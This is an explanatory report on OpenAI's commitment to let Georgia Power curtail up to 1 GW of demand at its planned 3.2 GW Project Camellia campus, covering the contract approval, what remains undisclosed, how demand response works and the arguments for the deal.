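# OpenAI's commitment to let Georgia Power cut 1 GW of demand at Project Camellia

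## The campus, the utility and how demand response works

Project Camellia is a data center campus that OpenAI plans to build in Effingham County, Georgia, about 30 miles northwest of Savannah. At full size it will need 3.2 gigawatts (GW) of electricity. Georgia Power, the utility that will supply the campus, may cut its delivery by up to 1 GW when the grid is under strain. The two companies announced this commitment on 22 July 2026, and the contract that contains it won approval on 26 August. On 2 November OpenAI presented the commitment as the starting point of a national effort called the Grid Protectors Program.

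The campus will be the largest single user of electricity in the state. Kann (2026), in *Georgia Power deal to serve $20B OpenAI data center*, compared its needs to the output of three of the nuclear reactors at Plant Vogtle in eastern Georgia. Camellia's full demand equals almost 15 percent of Georgia Power's whole system, which the state regulator put at 22,000 MW in its *2025 Data Center Fact Sheet* (2025).

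### The campus

OpenAI is designing and developing the campus itself instead of leasing space from a data center operator, as w.media's *OpenAI plans to build its own 3.2 GW data center campus* (2026) notes. It is also the customer for the campus's power, so the company that promised to use less power on request can design the buildings to make that possible. Much of the design is still undecided. OpenAI wrote in its announcement of the project, *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* (2026), that significant work remained on infrastructure, phasing, financing and the operating model.

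The site covers about 1,400 acres of the Savannah Gateway Industrial Hub, an industrial park just outside the town of Rincon. The county's Industrial Development Authority owned the land when the project became public, and the planning papers name Octans GA LLC as the developer, according to The Current GA's *$20 billion OpenAI data center to open in Effingham County* (2026). Homes, a shopping center and an elementary school are nearby. Georgia Power representatives approached local officials in the fall of 2025 on behalf of a large technology company looking for a site, as WABE's *Anatomy of a secret Coastal Georgia data center deal* (2026) recounts, and some nine months of private negotiation followed.

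County leaders put the investment at $20 billion, which is also the minimum OpenAI must spend to receive its local incentives, according to Spiess in *OpenAI Plans $20B Data Center Development Near Savannah, Georgia*. Sachin Katti, OpenAI's vice president of compute strategy, told Bloomberg that the finished campus would cost more than $30 billion, according to w.media.

Power will arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032. Neither company's July announcement gives the megawatts for each year, so it is unclear when the campus will be large enough to cut its demand by 1,000 MW.

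### Where the project stands

The campus needs approval from state regulators for its power contract and from Effingham County for its buildings and land. The county could not begin its part of the process until the Coastal Regional Commission, a planning body for the Georgia coast, had assessed the project under a state procedure for very large developments. The Current GA's *As Effingham County data center plan advances* (2026) reported that the county's first filing left the questions on water, energy supply and environmental effects blank. The commission released its final report on 26 August, the day the power contract won approval. The report listed concerns including wetlands, flooding and stormwater. Buildings and pavement will cover about 65 percent of the site, according to the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Data Center Moves Forward*.

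County officials had hoped to review the preliminary site plan in mid-September. The vote slipped to 3 November, election day, and residents objected to that date and to a federal permit to fill 72 acres of wetlands, as the Effingham Herald's *Effingham County to Vote on OpenAI Data Center Plan on Election Day* (2026) reported. Commissioners then postponed the vote two more weeks. They approved the plan unanimously on 17 November, according to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026). The approved layout has six buildings, up from four in the July plan, with the same total of about 4 million square feet.

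Van Brimmer (2026), in *Site plan for giant OpenAI data center approved on Georgia coast*, describes that vote as the second of three reviews. The third, of a detailed development plan, must come before OpenAI breaks ground. According to the Statesboro Herald's *Effingham delays vote on site plan* (2026), OpenAI's representative told commissioners that many engineering details would wait for that stage. Crews are already preparing the site, and construction is due to begin early in 2027. Opponents have filed three lawsuits, the latest of which alleges conspiracy and racketeering. The county has postponed until January a proposed moratorium on data centers, which would apply only to future projects.

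Georgia Power also still has to build substations and transmission lines for the campus. Its spokesman, Joshua Peacock, told the Effingham Herald in August that planning and building them "takes a while". So as of December 2026, no one can test the gigawatt commitment on the campus, and the evidence has to come from the contract's published terms and the performance of other data centers.

### The utility and its regulator

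Georgia Power runs nuclear, coal, gas, hydroelectric, solar and wind plants, as well as the lines that deliver electricity to its customers. In some American states, one company owns the power plants and sells into a market, while another owns the wires. Georgia Power (2026) describes itself as the largest electric subsidiary of Southern Company, serving 2.8 million customers in all but four of Georgia's 159 counties. It will therefore both decide when to cut Camellia's supply and propose new power plants for the state.

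Proposals of that kind go to the Georgia Public Service Commission (PSC), which has five elected commissioners. The PSC sets Georgia Power's rates and must approve any change to the company's rules for serving customers. The PSC staff examine the company's filings and make recommendations to the commissioners. Kann writes that anger over a series of rate increases helped unseat two Republican commissioners in 2025.

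### Power, energy and the peak

Power is the rate at which a customer uses electricity, and energy is the amount used over a period. A megawatt is a unit of power. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a unit of energy: one megawatt used for one hour. (News reports about Camellia sometimes speak of "gigawatts of energy", by which they mean power.)

Suppose the finished campus is running at its full 3,200 MW and Georgia Power calls for the whole 1,000 MW cut for, say, four hours. The campus's demand would drop by nearly a third, to 2,200 MW, and it would use 4,000 MWh less over the four hours. That is only about 5 percent of the 76,800 MWh it would otherwise have used that day, and a negligible share of the roughly 28 million MWh it would use in a year at full power.

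OpenAI says that 1,000 MW equals the average demand of roughly 700,000 households (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches Grid Protectors Program to Ease Strain on U.S. Power Grid*, 2026). That is about 1.4 kilowatts per household, averaged over the year. A home draws much more when its heating or air conditioning is running hard, so 1,000 MW would supply considerably fewer than 700,000 homes in the hours when a cut would be most useful.

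Those hours matter so much because a grid can store only a little electricity. Batteries and pumped-water reservoirs can move some of it from one part of the day to another, but power plants must produce most electricity at the moment customers use it. A utility must therefore own or buy enough capacity for the system peak, the hour in which its customers together draw the most power. Capacity here means the power the utility can count on in that hour. Because plants break down and forecasts can be wrong, utilities also hold some capacity above the forecast peak, called the reserve margin.

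Suppose a utility's demand peaks at 20,000 MW and exceeds 19,000 MW in only 40 hours of the year. The last 1,000 MW of its plants would run for those 40 hours and sit idle for the other 8,720, but customers would pay for them all year. If a large customer could be relied on to use 1,000 MW less during those 40 hours, the utility wouldn't need the plants. Demand response is valuable because it can replace plants like these, and that value depends on the customer cutting its demand every time. A customer that did so in only 35 of the 40 hours would leave the utility short in the other five.

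In Georgia, such hours can come in summer or winter. In summer, air conditioners raise demand from hot afternoons into the evening. In winter, the strain tends to come around dawn on the coldest days. Many homes in the South heat with electricity, often using heat pumps, which work less well as the air gets colder and then switch on backup heating coils that draw far more power. Solar panels, which help on summer afternoons, produce almost nothing before a winter sunrise. OpenAI's *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* mentions "a northern cold snap" and "a southern heat wave", but a campus in Georgia has to be ready for both cold and heat.

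### What happens in a demand response event

In demand response, a customer uses less power when the utility needs it to. Contracts differ in their details, but most events follow much the same course.

The utility's operators compare the demand they expect over the coming hours or days with the power plants they expect to have available. If unusual cold is forecast, or a large plant fails on a hot day, they may find that they will have too little spare capacity. They then tell the customer how much to reduce its demand, when to start and usually how long the event will last. Notice can range from a few minutes to a day. A factory with a day's warning can reschedule a shift, but one with only ten minutes has to be able to stop machines at once.

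At the set time, the customer reduces its load. It can switch equipment off, run it more slowly, or power it from its own batteries or generators, which lowers the draw from the grid without stopping any work. The site's meter records the reduction. When demand eases or the missing plant returns to service, the operators end the event and the customer raises its load again, often in steps, because several hundred megawatts coming back at once could cause a new problem. Postponed work may then push the customer's use above its normal level for a while.

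Utilities call such a reduction a curtailment. In some programs the customer makes the cut, and in others the utility makes it directly. In its July statement, Georgia Power said both that OpenAI "will reduce its power use in times of high demand" and that the utility "will have the ability to reduce energy delivered" to the site. Demand that the utility may curtail is called flexible load, and Camellia will have up to 1,000 MW of it. The rest is firm load, which the utility must be ready to serve at all times, including at the peak. The finished campus will have at least 2,200 MW of firm load.

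A rolling blackout also reduces demand in a shortage, but the customers who lose power have not agreed to it. Operators disconnect one group of neighborhoods, usually for an hour or less, then restore it and disconnect the next. They do this when nothing else will balance supply and demand, because a grid that stays out of balance can fail altogether. Utilities use demand response before resorting to blackouts. If a large customer does not make a reduction the utility counted on, the shortage remains, and in a severe enough emergency the utility may have to cut off households.

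### The rules for large customers

Georgia wrote special rules for customers like Camellia before OpenAI approached the county. In 2022, Georgia Power expected to need 400 MW of additional generation over the following seven years, according to the Georgia Public Service Commission. As data centers multiplied, it raised that estimate to 6,600 MW a year later and to 8,500 MW by 2025. The commissioners worried that Georgia Power would build plants for customers who might then leave, and that everyone else would have to pay for those plants.

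The Georgia Public Service Commission voted unanimously for new rules on 23 January 2025 (*PSC Approves Rule to Allow New Power Usage Terms for Data Centers*, 2025). The rules cover new customers of 100 MW or more, and Camellia is 32 times that size. Georgia Power may charge these customers for the plants and lines that serve them, as well as for the connections at their own sites. It may also sign contracts of up to 15 years, where 5 had been the norm, and require a minimum bill, which the customer owes however little power it uses. The agreement with OpenAI is longer, at 25 years.

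The January vote required Georgia Power to submit its large-load contracts to the PSC. The commission's *Order on Georgia Power Company's Revision to Rules and Regulations* of 15 April 2025 gave its staff the right to object to them. Under that order, Georgia Power files each contract at least 30 days before signing it. The staff may object to a minimum bill that it considers too low, or to changes from the standard terms that leave existing customers exposed to the cost of serving the new one. If the staff files no objection within 30 days, the contract counts as approved. If it does object, the contract is still approved unless the commissioners act within another 30 days. A contract for any amount of power can therefore take effect without a vote by the elected commissioners. Georgia Power filed its contract with OpenAI under this procedure on 15 July 2026, a week before the public first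 heard of the project.

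## What the agreement says and what is not public

The contract is secret. Georgia Power sent the signed version to the PSC on 27 August 2026, the day after the contract was approved. In its short cover letter, *Executed Large Load Contract Filing* (2026), the company gave the amount of power as 3,210 MW and claimed the entire contract as a trade secret, noting that a nondisclosure agreement covers its terms. Georgia Power had redacted its six earlier large-load contracts just as completely, according to AJC's *Georgia Power deal to power OpenAI data center is approved* (2026).

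The public knows about the 1 GW commitment mainly from the two companies' press announcements, which do not quote the clause.

A public summary of the contract may reveal a little more. Georgia Power promised to file one within ten days, by 5 September, in the joint statement of 26 August that settled the contract's approval with the commission's staff (Georgia Public Service Commission, 2026). The Current's *PSC boosts safeguards in Georgia Power's massive contract with OpenAI* (2026) listed this promise among the gains in transparency. But the joint statement does not specify what a summary must cover, and AJC said it was unclear how detailed such filings would be. Georgia Power could keep its promise without disclosing when or how it may cut the campus's supply.

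### The published terms

Georgia Power gave the fullest account in its release of 22 July, writing that OpenAI had agreed to provide "up to 1,000 MW of flexible demand response". The words "up to" set a maximum but no minimum. They may mean that Georgia Power can request any amount up to 1,000 MW and OpenAI must deliver it, but they would also fit a contract in which the full amount is available only in some seasons or at some hours of the day. The difference matters for planning because Georgia Power can do without 1,000 MW of power plants only if it can rely on the whole cut at the system peak.

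The company also called the commitment one of the largest in the country at a single facility. *A new milestone for smart, affordable electricity growth* (Terrell, 2026) reports that Google had reached 1 GW by March 2026 through contracts with several utilities. At Camellia, the whole gigawatt depends on one campus and one customer, so a single failure there could leave Georgia Power without any of the promised reduction.

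The agreement runs for 25 years, but the July release doesn't give the starting year. The finished campus would be under contract for about 19 years, from 2032 to 2051, if the term began at signing in August 2026, or about 21 years if it begins with the first delivery of power in 2028. It is also unclear whether the demand Georgia Power can cut stays at 1,000 MW for the whole term. OpenAI will probably replace the computers several times in 25 years, and the new ones may be easier or harder to slow down. OpenAI may also be able to leave early, since the joint statement covers at length large customers who leave before the initial term ends. Georgia Power would then lose the demand response, but also the 3,200 MW of demand that came with it.

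Georgia Power may reduce delivery "during certain times to support the stability and reliability of the electric grid". The version of the release on Georgia Power's own website mentions stability but not reliability. This probably doesn't narrow Georgia Power's right, since both versions also mention "times of high demand" and the missing word looks like an edit. A strict reading would make the right narrower, because engineers use "stability" for a grid's ability to keep its frequency and voltage steady after a sudden disturbance, while reliability also includes having enough capacity to meet demand.

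On the same day, OpenAI separately promised that when demand is high, Camellia will lower its own use "before residential customers are impacted", which few data centers have been built to do. OpenAI did not say by how many megawatts. Georgia Power's release contains nothing about cutting the campus's power before that of households.

How much the promise commits OpenAI to do depends on what it meant by "impacted". A rolling blackout clearly affects a household. So, more mildly, does a request from the utility for everyone to turn down the heating, or an expensive hour of generation that ends up on the household's bill. Georgia Power might call on the campus only once in several years if OpenAI meant blackouts alone, but more often if it also meant appeals to save power. OpenAI also promised that an independent firm would publicly audit its commitments every year, including this one, but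 the auditor would first have to decide what the promise means.

### The wording in July, August and November

The trade magazine tEDmag reprinted the release that Georgia Power issued when the contract won approval. *Georgia Power’s 3.2-GW OpenAI Power Deal Approved* says the utility can reduce delivery "during periods of high demand", instead of using the vaguer phrase "certain times". The table compares this wording with the other public documents.

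| Date (2026) | Document | Size of the cut | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | OpenAI's announcement | No figure | "during periods of high demand", before residential customers are affected |
| 22 July | Georgia Power's release | Up to 1,000 MW | "in times of high demand"; "during certain times" |
| 26 August | Georgia Power's release, in tEDmag | Up to 1,000 MW | "during periods of high demand" |
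| 26 August | Joint statement of PSC staff and Georgia Power | No mention | No mention |
| 2 November | OpenAI's Grid Protectors announcement | Up to 1,000 MW | "when the grid is under strain", written about future campuses |

Accounts of the agreement all give the amount as 1 GW, but they word the timing of the cuts differently, and journalists have added their own versions. WSB-TV, an Atlanta television station, reported that Georgia Power could curtail the campus during "peak grid demand". Kann wrote of times "when demand from other customers surges".

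These phrases could describe different contracts. Demand is high on many summer afternoons, the system peak is a single hour, and a utility may go a year without an emergency. An emergency can come when demand is modest, for example in April, when several plants may be closed for maintenance and another one fails. A right to curtail the campus "when the grid is under strain" would cover that emergency, but a right limited to "periods of high demand" might not.

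The joint statement covers how Georgia Power will track what large customers pay and who bears the loss if one of them leaves. It does not mention curtailment. The PSC staff reviewed the contract and its supporting documents, so they have presumably read the curtailment terms, but they published no conditions on them.

OpenAI launched the Grid Protectors Program ten weeks after the contract won approval. The program covers the campuses that OpenAI develops itself in the United States. *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* (Geman, 2026) reports that the program "envisions going national" with the commitments already made in Georgia. For future campuses, OpenAI will work out with each utility "how much demand can be reduced, how quickly and for how long", and will announce the details as they are settled.

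The announcement added almost no new information about Georgia. The 1,000 MW figure had been public since July, and the forecast of customer savings that OpenAI cited came from Georgia Power's August release. OpenAI said it would agree with utilities elsewhere on the size, speed and duration of cuts, but only the maximum size is public for Georgia. The announcement did add a comparison with 700,000 households. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI also acknowledged that flexibility cannot replace investment in new energy supply and transmission.

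The announcement also shows a change of attitude in the industry. John McCarrick, OpenAI's head of energy policy, told Geman that about a year earlier a large data center company was still defending "the five nines", the standard that a data center must be available 99.999 percent of the time. That allows about five minutes of interruption a year. McCarrick doesn't think anyone defends the standard now. A hundred hours of curtailment is more than 1 percent of the year, so a company that held its grid supply to the old standard could not have agreed to it.

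Some coverage made the program sound further along than it is. Tom's Hardware wrote in the headline of *OpenAI introduces program to reduce AI data center energy demand* that the company is "testing" the system in Georgia, but the campus there will receive no power before 2028.

Neither company has published a temperature, a level of demand or a grid alert that would trigger a cut at Camellia. The "northern cold snap" and "southern heat wave" in OpenAI's November announcement are examples of when families need electricity most, not terms of the contract. OpenAI had used similar examples in a filing to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates electricity transmission between states. The filing mentioned supporting the grid "during times of extreme heat or cold" and named an earlier program, the Grid Flexibility Initiative.

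### What a complete contract would specify

A working demand response contract has to settle at least nine things. The companies' announcements give part of an answer on two of them.

| Term | What it settles | In the companies' announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The conditions in which the utility may call a cut | High demand and support for the grid, with no threshold |
| Notice | How much warning the customer gets | Nothing |
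| Speed | How fast the load must fall once the cut begins | Nothing |
| Hours per event | How long one cut may last | Nothing |
| Events per year | How often the utility may call | Nothing |
| Baseline | The level of use from which the cut is measured | Nothing |
| Payment or discount | What the customer gets in return | Nothing |
| Penalty | What the customer owes if it fails to cut | Nothing |
| Start date | When the utility may first call a cut | Power arrives from 2028; no date for the first cut |

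The problems Georgia Power can solve with the 1 GW cut depend on how much notice it must give and how quickly the campus must respond. One gigawatt is roughly the output of one reactor at Plant Vogtle. If a reactor shut down without warning, the cut could make up for nearly all of the loss, but only if it came within minutes. If the campus were entitled to a day's notice, it could not be required to respond in time. It could still help on a cold morning that had been forecast, which may be enough for planning around the winter peak.

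The limits on hours matter to both sides. Suppose the contract allows 100 hours of curtailment a year. Georgia Power might use them in 25 four-hour events, and OpenAI could postpone some work until the evening. Or it might use almost all of them in one four-day winter storm. The total energy cut would be about the same, but OpenAI would lose nearly a third of the campus's grid power for most of a week. Batteries that could cover the whole cut would have to hold 4,000 MWh for a four-hour event and 96,000 MWh for the four-day storm. If the contract rules out such long events, Georgia Power needs another source of power for the rest of the storm.

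The baseline is less obvious, and it could change the size of the cut by hundreds of megawatts. A contract can require the customer to use a fixed amount less than it otherwise would, or to reduce its demand to a fixed level. The two rules give the same result when Camellia is drawing its full 3,200 MW, because a cut of 1,000 MW leaves 2,200 MW. But if some of the computers are idle and the campus is drawing 2,700 MW when Georgia Power calls for a cut, the first rule would require it to drop by 1,000 MW, to 1,700 MW, while the second would require a drop of only 500 MW, to 2,200 MW.

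The published phrase "up to 1,000 MW" would fit either a fixed level or a fixed reduction. A fixed level is easy to check, because the meter shows whether the campus is above it. It also gives the utility a limit on what the campus will draw at the worst moment, which the utility needs for planning. A fixed reduction requires someone to estimate what the campus would have drawn if the utility had not called for a cut, and a customer can inflate that estimate by running more equipment just before the call.

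Only the general rules on payment are public. Under the PSC's order, a large-load customer pays the higher of the standard rates or its minimum bill in each billing period. The environmental group NRDC (2026) quoted that rule in a letter opposing the contract. Using less power during a cut therefore lowers OpenAI's bill only if it is paying more than the minimum, in which case it saves the charges for the energy it didn't use. The public rules don't establish whether OpenAI also receives a payment for being available to cut its demand.

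A discount could also be part of the minimum bill. According to the joint statement, Georgia Power bases minimum bills on a forecast of what it will cost to serve the customer. Serving a campus that needs 2,200 MW at the peak should take fewer power plants than serving one that needs 3,200 MW. The joint statement and the announcements don't specify whether Georgia Power's forecast for OpenAI reflects that difference.

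How much a penalty matters depends on who controls the cut. If Georgia Power can lower the supply with its own equipment, it doesn't need OpenAI's cooperation, and a penalty is only a backup. If the cut depends on OpenAI slowing its computers when asked, much of the promise's credibility depends on the penalty. In some hours a gigawatt of computing could be worth far more to OpenAI than the electricity it uses, so paying a small penalty might be cheaper than complying. The termination payments mentioned in the joint statement apply when a customer leaves, not when it stays and fails to reduce its load.

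Peter Hubbard, a Democrat elected to the PSC in 2025, said in August that the contract had no effective date until both parties signed it, according to WABE's *State regulator reviews OpenAI-Georgia Power contract*. Georgia Power described the contract as "fully executed" on 27 August, so both had signed by then. The date from which Georgia Power may call a cut is separate. It could be the day the first building receives power in 2028, the day the campus reaches full size in 2032, or any time in between.

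### How much a gigawatt is

A full cut would reduce the finished campus's demand by 31 percent, a little less than the "one-third" in some news reports. The campus would still need about as much power as two Vogtle reactors produce.

Georgia Power says OpenAI will "provide" 1,000 MW of demand response, and explains in the same sentence that OpenAI "will reduce its power use". Nothing the companies have announced commits OpenAI to sending power back to the utility. *OpenAI Just Signed a 25-Year Deal for 3.2 Gigawatts in Georgia*, an analysis on the website Live in the Future, wrongly describes a "reverse-flow provision" under which OpenAI would "feed 1,000 MW back during emergencies" and so become a power source for the utility, possibly because of the word "provide" in Georgia Power's statement.

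The published commitment requires OpenAI only to draw less power from the grid, even if it installs batteries or generators to help it meet a call. It is easy to mistake this for a promise to send power to the grid, because a megawatt that the campus doesn't use helps the grid about as much as an extra megawatt from a power plant. But a campus that went from drawing 3,200 MW to sending out 1,000 MW would improve the grid's balance by 4,200 MW, more than four times what OpenAI has promised.

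OpenAI's comparison with 700,000 households is sound, and if anything slightly low, as long as it refers to average use. One gigawatt divided among 700,000 households is 1.43 kilowatts each, or about 12,500 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year (1,040 a month). Georgia Power's "typical" residential customer uses 1,000 kWh a month, which would make the gigawatt equal to about 730,000 homes. At the national average of about 10,500 kWh a year, which Live in the Future cites, it would equal more than 830,000.

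The number of homes that 1 GW can supply during a cut depends on how much power each home is drawing at the time. AJC notes that many Georgia homes use well over 1,000 kWh a month, especially in summer. If homes drew 4 kilowatts each on a freezing morning, 1 GW would supply 250,000 of them rather than 700,000. The 4-kilowatt figure is only an illustration, since a house with gas heating may draw less and the backup coils of one heat pump can draw more by themselves. The lower estimate is more relevant to a program meant to protect families in a cold snap.

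OpenAI added that 700,000 households is more than Washington, D.C., and Boston have combined. The comparison leaves out those cities' offices, hospitals and trains. It also describes a rate of use, so a four-hour cut frees enough power for those homes for four hours.

Cutting the full 1 GW for 100 hours would reduce electricity use by 100,000 MWh, or about 0.4 percent of what the campus would use in a year at full load. Live in the Future assumed 400 to 600 hours a year when it estimated the value of the commitment, which would be 1.4 to 2.1 percent. Those hours are the website's own guess, and no published term supports them. Even at 600 hours, the commitment would do little to lower the campus's total electricity use or the resulting emissions, and its value comes from when the cuts are made.

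These figures all assume a finished campus. Camellia will be smaller until 2032, and it cannot cut more power than it is drawing. The cut available in 2029, for example, also depends on how the contract divides a partly built campus between firm and flexible load. Georgia Power might treat the same 31 percent as flexible at every stage, count the first 2,200 MW as firm and only the later buildings as flexible, or count the first 1,000 MW as flexible and the rest as firm. The table shows the largest cut available under each rule.

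| Campus demand | Same share flexible at every stage | First 2,200 MW firm | First 1,000 MW flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 MW | 250 MW | 0 | 800 MW |
| 1,600 MW | 500 MW | 0 | 1,000 MW |
| 2,400 MW | 750 MW | 200 MW | 1,000 MW |
| 3,200 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW | 1,000 MW |

Whether the flexible 1,000 MW comes first or last matters most while Georgia Power is still building plants and lines for its new customers. If the first 1,000 MW is flexible, the campus could cut demand as soon as it opens and would need no firm supply until it grew past that size. If the first 2,200 MW is firm, Georgia Power would have to secure supply for more than two-thirds of the campus's final demand before OpenAI had to cut any.

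## The case OpenAI and Georgia Power make for the commitment

OpenAI and Georgia Power argue that a customer as large as Camellia lowers other people's costs in most hours of the year, and that cutting its demand addresses the few hours when it would raise them. They add that the flexible load lets Georgia Power build less, and that the utility will have a contractual right to reduce delivery.

### Spreading the cost of the grid

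Much of what a utility spends on plants, lines and substations doesn't depend on how much electricity it sells. Georgia Power recovers this money through its rates, so each additional sale can leave a little less for other customers to cover. Geman reports that OpenAI makes this argument in its November post and adds that flexibility can curb demand at busy times.

The argument works best for a customer with steady demand. A home that averages 1.4 kilowatts but draws 4 on a freezing morning needs equipment that sits mostly idle, while a data center runs day and night and would use its share of the grid nearly all the time. The grid usually has room for a data center because utilities build for peak demand. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* points out that the American grid has more supply than it needs most of the time.

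But a customer that runs all the time also uses power at the system peak. If the utility has to build plants to serve it in that hour, the new fixed costs may cancel the gain from the extra sales. Curtailing the customer's demand at the peak could reduce the need for those plants.

Some invented figures show how the two parts of the argument fit together. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $6 billion a year and sells 100 million MWh, so its fixed costs average $60 per MWh. A campus like Camellia then buys another 25 million MWh a year, which is what 3,200 MW would use at about 90 percent of full power. The utility must build new plants to serve the firm part of the campus's demand. The table gives the fixed cost per MWh if those plants cost $400,000 or $600,000 a year for each megawatt of firm load.

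| | Plants at $400,000 per MW | Plants at $600,000 per MW |
|---|---|---|
| No campus | $60.00 | $60.00 |
| Campus with 3,200 MW firm | $58.24 | $63.36 |
| Campus with 2,200 MW firm | $55.04 | $58.56 |

A flexible campus lowers the average with both the cheaper and the more expensive plants. An inflexible campus raises it with the more expensive plants and lowers it with the cheaper ones, where flexibility makes the saving nearly three times as large. 100 hours of full curtailment would cost the utility only 0.4 percent of its revenue from the campus.

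An average can show whether there is a saving, but who receives it depends on the rates each group pays. OpenAI has promised to pay the full cost of the infrastructure and electric service that Camellia requires, and Georgia Power projects lower household bills from 2029 because of its large-load contracts and expected growth.

### Fewer new power plants

Georgia Power expects the demand response to let it "invest in fewer new generation resources to serve future growth", which would save customers money in the long term. If Georgia Power can count the finished campus as 2,200 MW at the system peak instead of 3,200 MW, it avoids the need for 1,000 MW of capacity and for the reserve margin it would have held on top of that.

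"Fewer" means fewer than Georgia Power would need for a wholly inflexible campus of the same size. The utility must still serve at least 2,200 MW more firm load than it would without Camellia. In its July release, the company doesn't name any plant it will cancel or postpone, or say how many megawatts it expects to avoid.

The agreement's 25-year length strengthens this part of the case because it covers much of the life of the power plant it might replace. A plant takes years to build and runs for decades, so a utility would be rash to cancel one because of a demand response contract that could lapse the following summer.

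Indiana Michigan Power, a utility in the Midwest, makes the same argument as Georgia Power. It expects a demand response agreement with Google to let it avoid investing in new generation, according to E&E News' *How data centers can learn to turn off and help the grid*. The public filings on that agreement leave out the size and length of the cuts, the date they begin and what Google receives in return, so they are no more informative than those in Georgia.

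Flexibility may also let data centers connect to the grid sooner. New transmission lines and similar infrastructure can take up to ten years to build, according to Energy Central's *Unlocking AI Potential with Data Center Flexibility*, while a data center that can reduce its load may be able to use existing capacity. Tom's Hardware lists this as a benefit of the Grid Protectors Program for OpenAI, whose campuses could connect without waiting for as many new power sources. That would give OpenAI a commercial reason to offer flexibility, but neither company said in its July announcement that the 1,000 MW would let Camellia start earlier.

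### A right to reduce delivery

Utilities often ask the public to save power on very hot or cold days. Many people do, but a utility can't know in advance how many will, so it can't rely on these appeals to avoid building a power plant. If the contract gives Georgia Power a usable right to reduce delivery, the cut at Camellia won't depend on whether OpenAI is willing to cooperate that day.

Signing in advance matters because OpenAI may have valuable work for the gigawatt just when Georgia Power needs it for other customers. OpenAI gave up the option of weighing each request against the work its computers were doing at the time. Aaron Mitchell, Georgia Power's senior vice president in charge of growth, described companies like OpenAI as making "real commitments".

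OpenAI also has its own reasons to keep the promise, because it wants to build more campuses and needs local and state approval for them while opposition to data centers is spreading. A week before OpenAI announced Camellia, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed an order aimed at a one-year moratorium on new data centers by large technology companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans 3.2-gigawatt data center in Georgia* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, told Axios that companies will win approval only if they are "actually doing right by these communities". If OpenAI refused to cut a campus's demand while nearby homes lost power, it would have a much harder time getting its next campus approved.

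Federal regulation is also moving toward flexible demand. Geman notes that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has ordered grid operators to justify or reform how they connect large customers, and that the order's terms favor flexible ones. A Senate permitting bill would explicitly let states require data centers to accept limits on power use as a condition of grid service. OpenAI may therefore be volunteering for limits that many of its competitors will later have to accept.

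### Giving up the "five nines"

The commitment would be of little use if a data center could not tolerate an interruption. John McCarrick of OpenAI thinks nobody still defends the "five nines" standard of 99.999% uptime, which allows only about five minutes of outage a year. Three nines would allow almost nine hours, and two nines about 88 hours.

The stricter standard makes sense for the work that many older data centers do. When a bank's computers stop, shoppers can't pay and cash machines may refuse withdrawals. A hospital may need a patient's records within seconds. Delaying such work for four hours defeats its purpose, even if the computers finish it later.

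AI companies can pause or postpone some of their work. Training a model can take weeks or months, and the computers regularly save a copy of their progress, called a checkpoint. If the operator pauses the run, it can restart from the latest checkpoint, so the pause delays the model but doesn't otherwise harm it. Companies can also postpone large jobs whose results no one needs immediately, such as classifying millions of documents or generating data for the next model.

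OpenAI says its computing sites can vary their demand because they differ greatly from the data centers of a few years ago, according to AtmoGreen Studio's *OpenAI veut des centres de données capables de lever le pied*. The article distinguishes training and other deferrable computing, which operators can slow down or move, from services that must respond in real time. Someone who asks ChatGPT a question, for example, won't wait until evening for the answer. OpenAI might send the question to a campus in another region, but that campus would need spare computers.

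How much of Camellia's work could wait therefore depends on what OpenAI uses the site for. OpenAI already trains its most advanced models at its first campus, in Abilene, Texas. It didn't specify in its July announcement how it will divide Camellia's computers between training and answering users, and the balance could change several times over 25 years.

McCarrick attributed the new attitude to improving technology, feedback from communities and a change in the industry's thinking. Grid operators used to assume that a 500 MW AI data center would always need its full 500 MW, Varun Sivaram said in NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress*. Sivaram has a commercial interest in the subject, as chief executive of Emerald AI, a startup developing software for flexible data centers. DCFlex, a three-year project on flexible data centers run by the research institute EPRI, grew from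 14 members to 45 within about a year of its launch, according to Energy Central. Google, Microsoft and Meta are among them. This growth is better evidence of interest than of a new industry standard, because joining a research project commits a company to much less than signing a curtailment contract does.

OpenAI could also accept less than "five nines" (99.999%) reliability from the grid and still maintain it for the computers, if the campus has enough batteries or generators to keep them running through a cut. McCarrick's remark would fit that arrangement as well as one in which OpenAI pauses its work.

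### What OpenAI concedes

According to Newsroom America, OpenAI doesn't present flexibility as a substitute for new energy supply and transmission. At Camellia, Georgia Power must serve the firm load even during a full cut and supply the whole campus for the rest of the year. The lines and substations must carry all 3,200 MW in ordinary hours, so the right to curtail does little to reduce the equipment needed at the campus itself.

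The same limit applies nationally. OpenAI cites a projection that American data centers will exceed 100 GW of capacity by 2030. Even if all of them could cut their demand by the same share as Camellia, the grid would still have to supply them with about 69 GW when it is most strained. That assumption is generous because many of those data centers already exist and most belong to other companies.

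OpenAI also says that its arrangements will differ from place to place, as its earlier plans for campuses in other states do. In Michigan, the utility DTE Energy is to supply a campus from existing resources and a new battery installation that the project pays for. In Milam County, Texas, OpenAI's partner SB Energy plans to build generation and storage to provide most of the campus's power, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Details Community-Focused Plans for Stargate AI Infrastructure Campuses*. A campus with its own power plants relieves the grid differently from one that agrees to curtailment, so the Georgia terms may not be a useful guide to what OpenAI will offer elsewhere. Both sites fall outside the Grid Protectors Program because partners are developing them.

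The ability to cut 1,000 MW doesn't help a utility that has built plants for a campus that never opens. OpenAI acknowledges that a project may be delayed, reduced or canceled, and says that long-term contracts and financial assurances can protect other customers if that happens.

### What the argument takes for granted

The cost-spreading argument holds only if OpenAI builds Camellia at close to its planned size, runs it steadily for many years, and pays at least what the campus adds to Georgia Power's costs. Paying exactly that amount protects other customers, but they gain only if OpenAI also contributes to the cost of the existing grid.

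The claim about power plants holds only if the campus cuts its demand in the hours that determine how much capacity Georgia needs, including cold winter mornings, and Georgia Power leaves the flexible load out of its plans for new capacity. If the utility builds for the full 3,200 MW, its right to curtail the campus may still help in an emergency, but customers will have paid for plants that the curtailment was supposed to make unnecessary.

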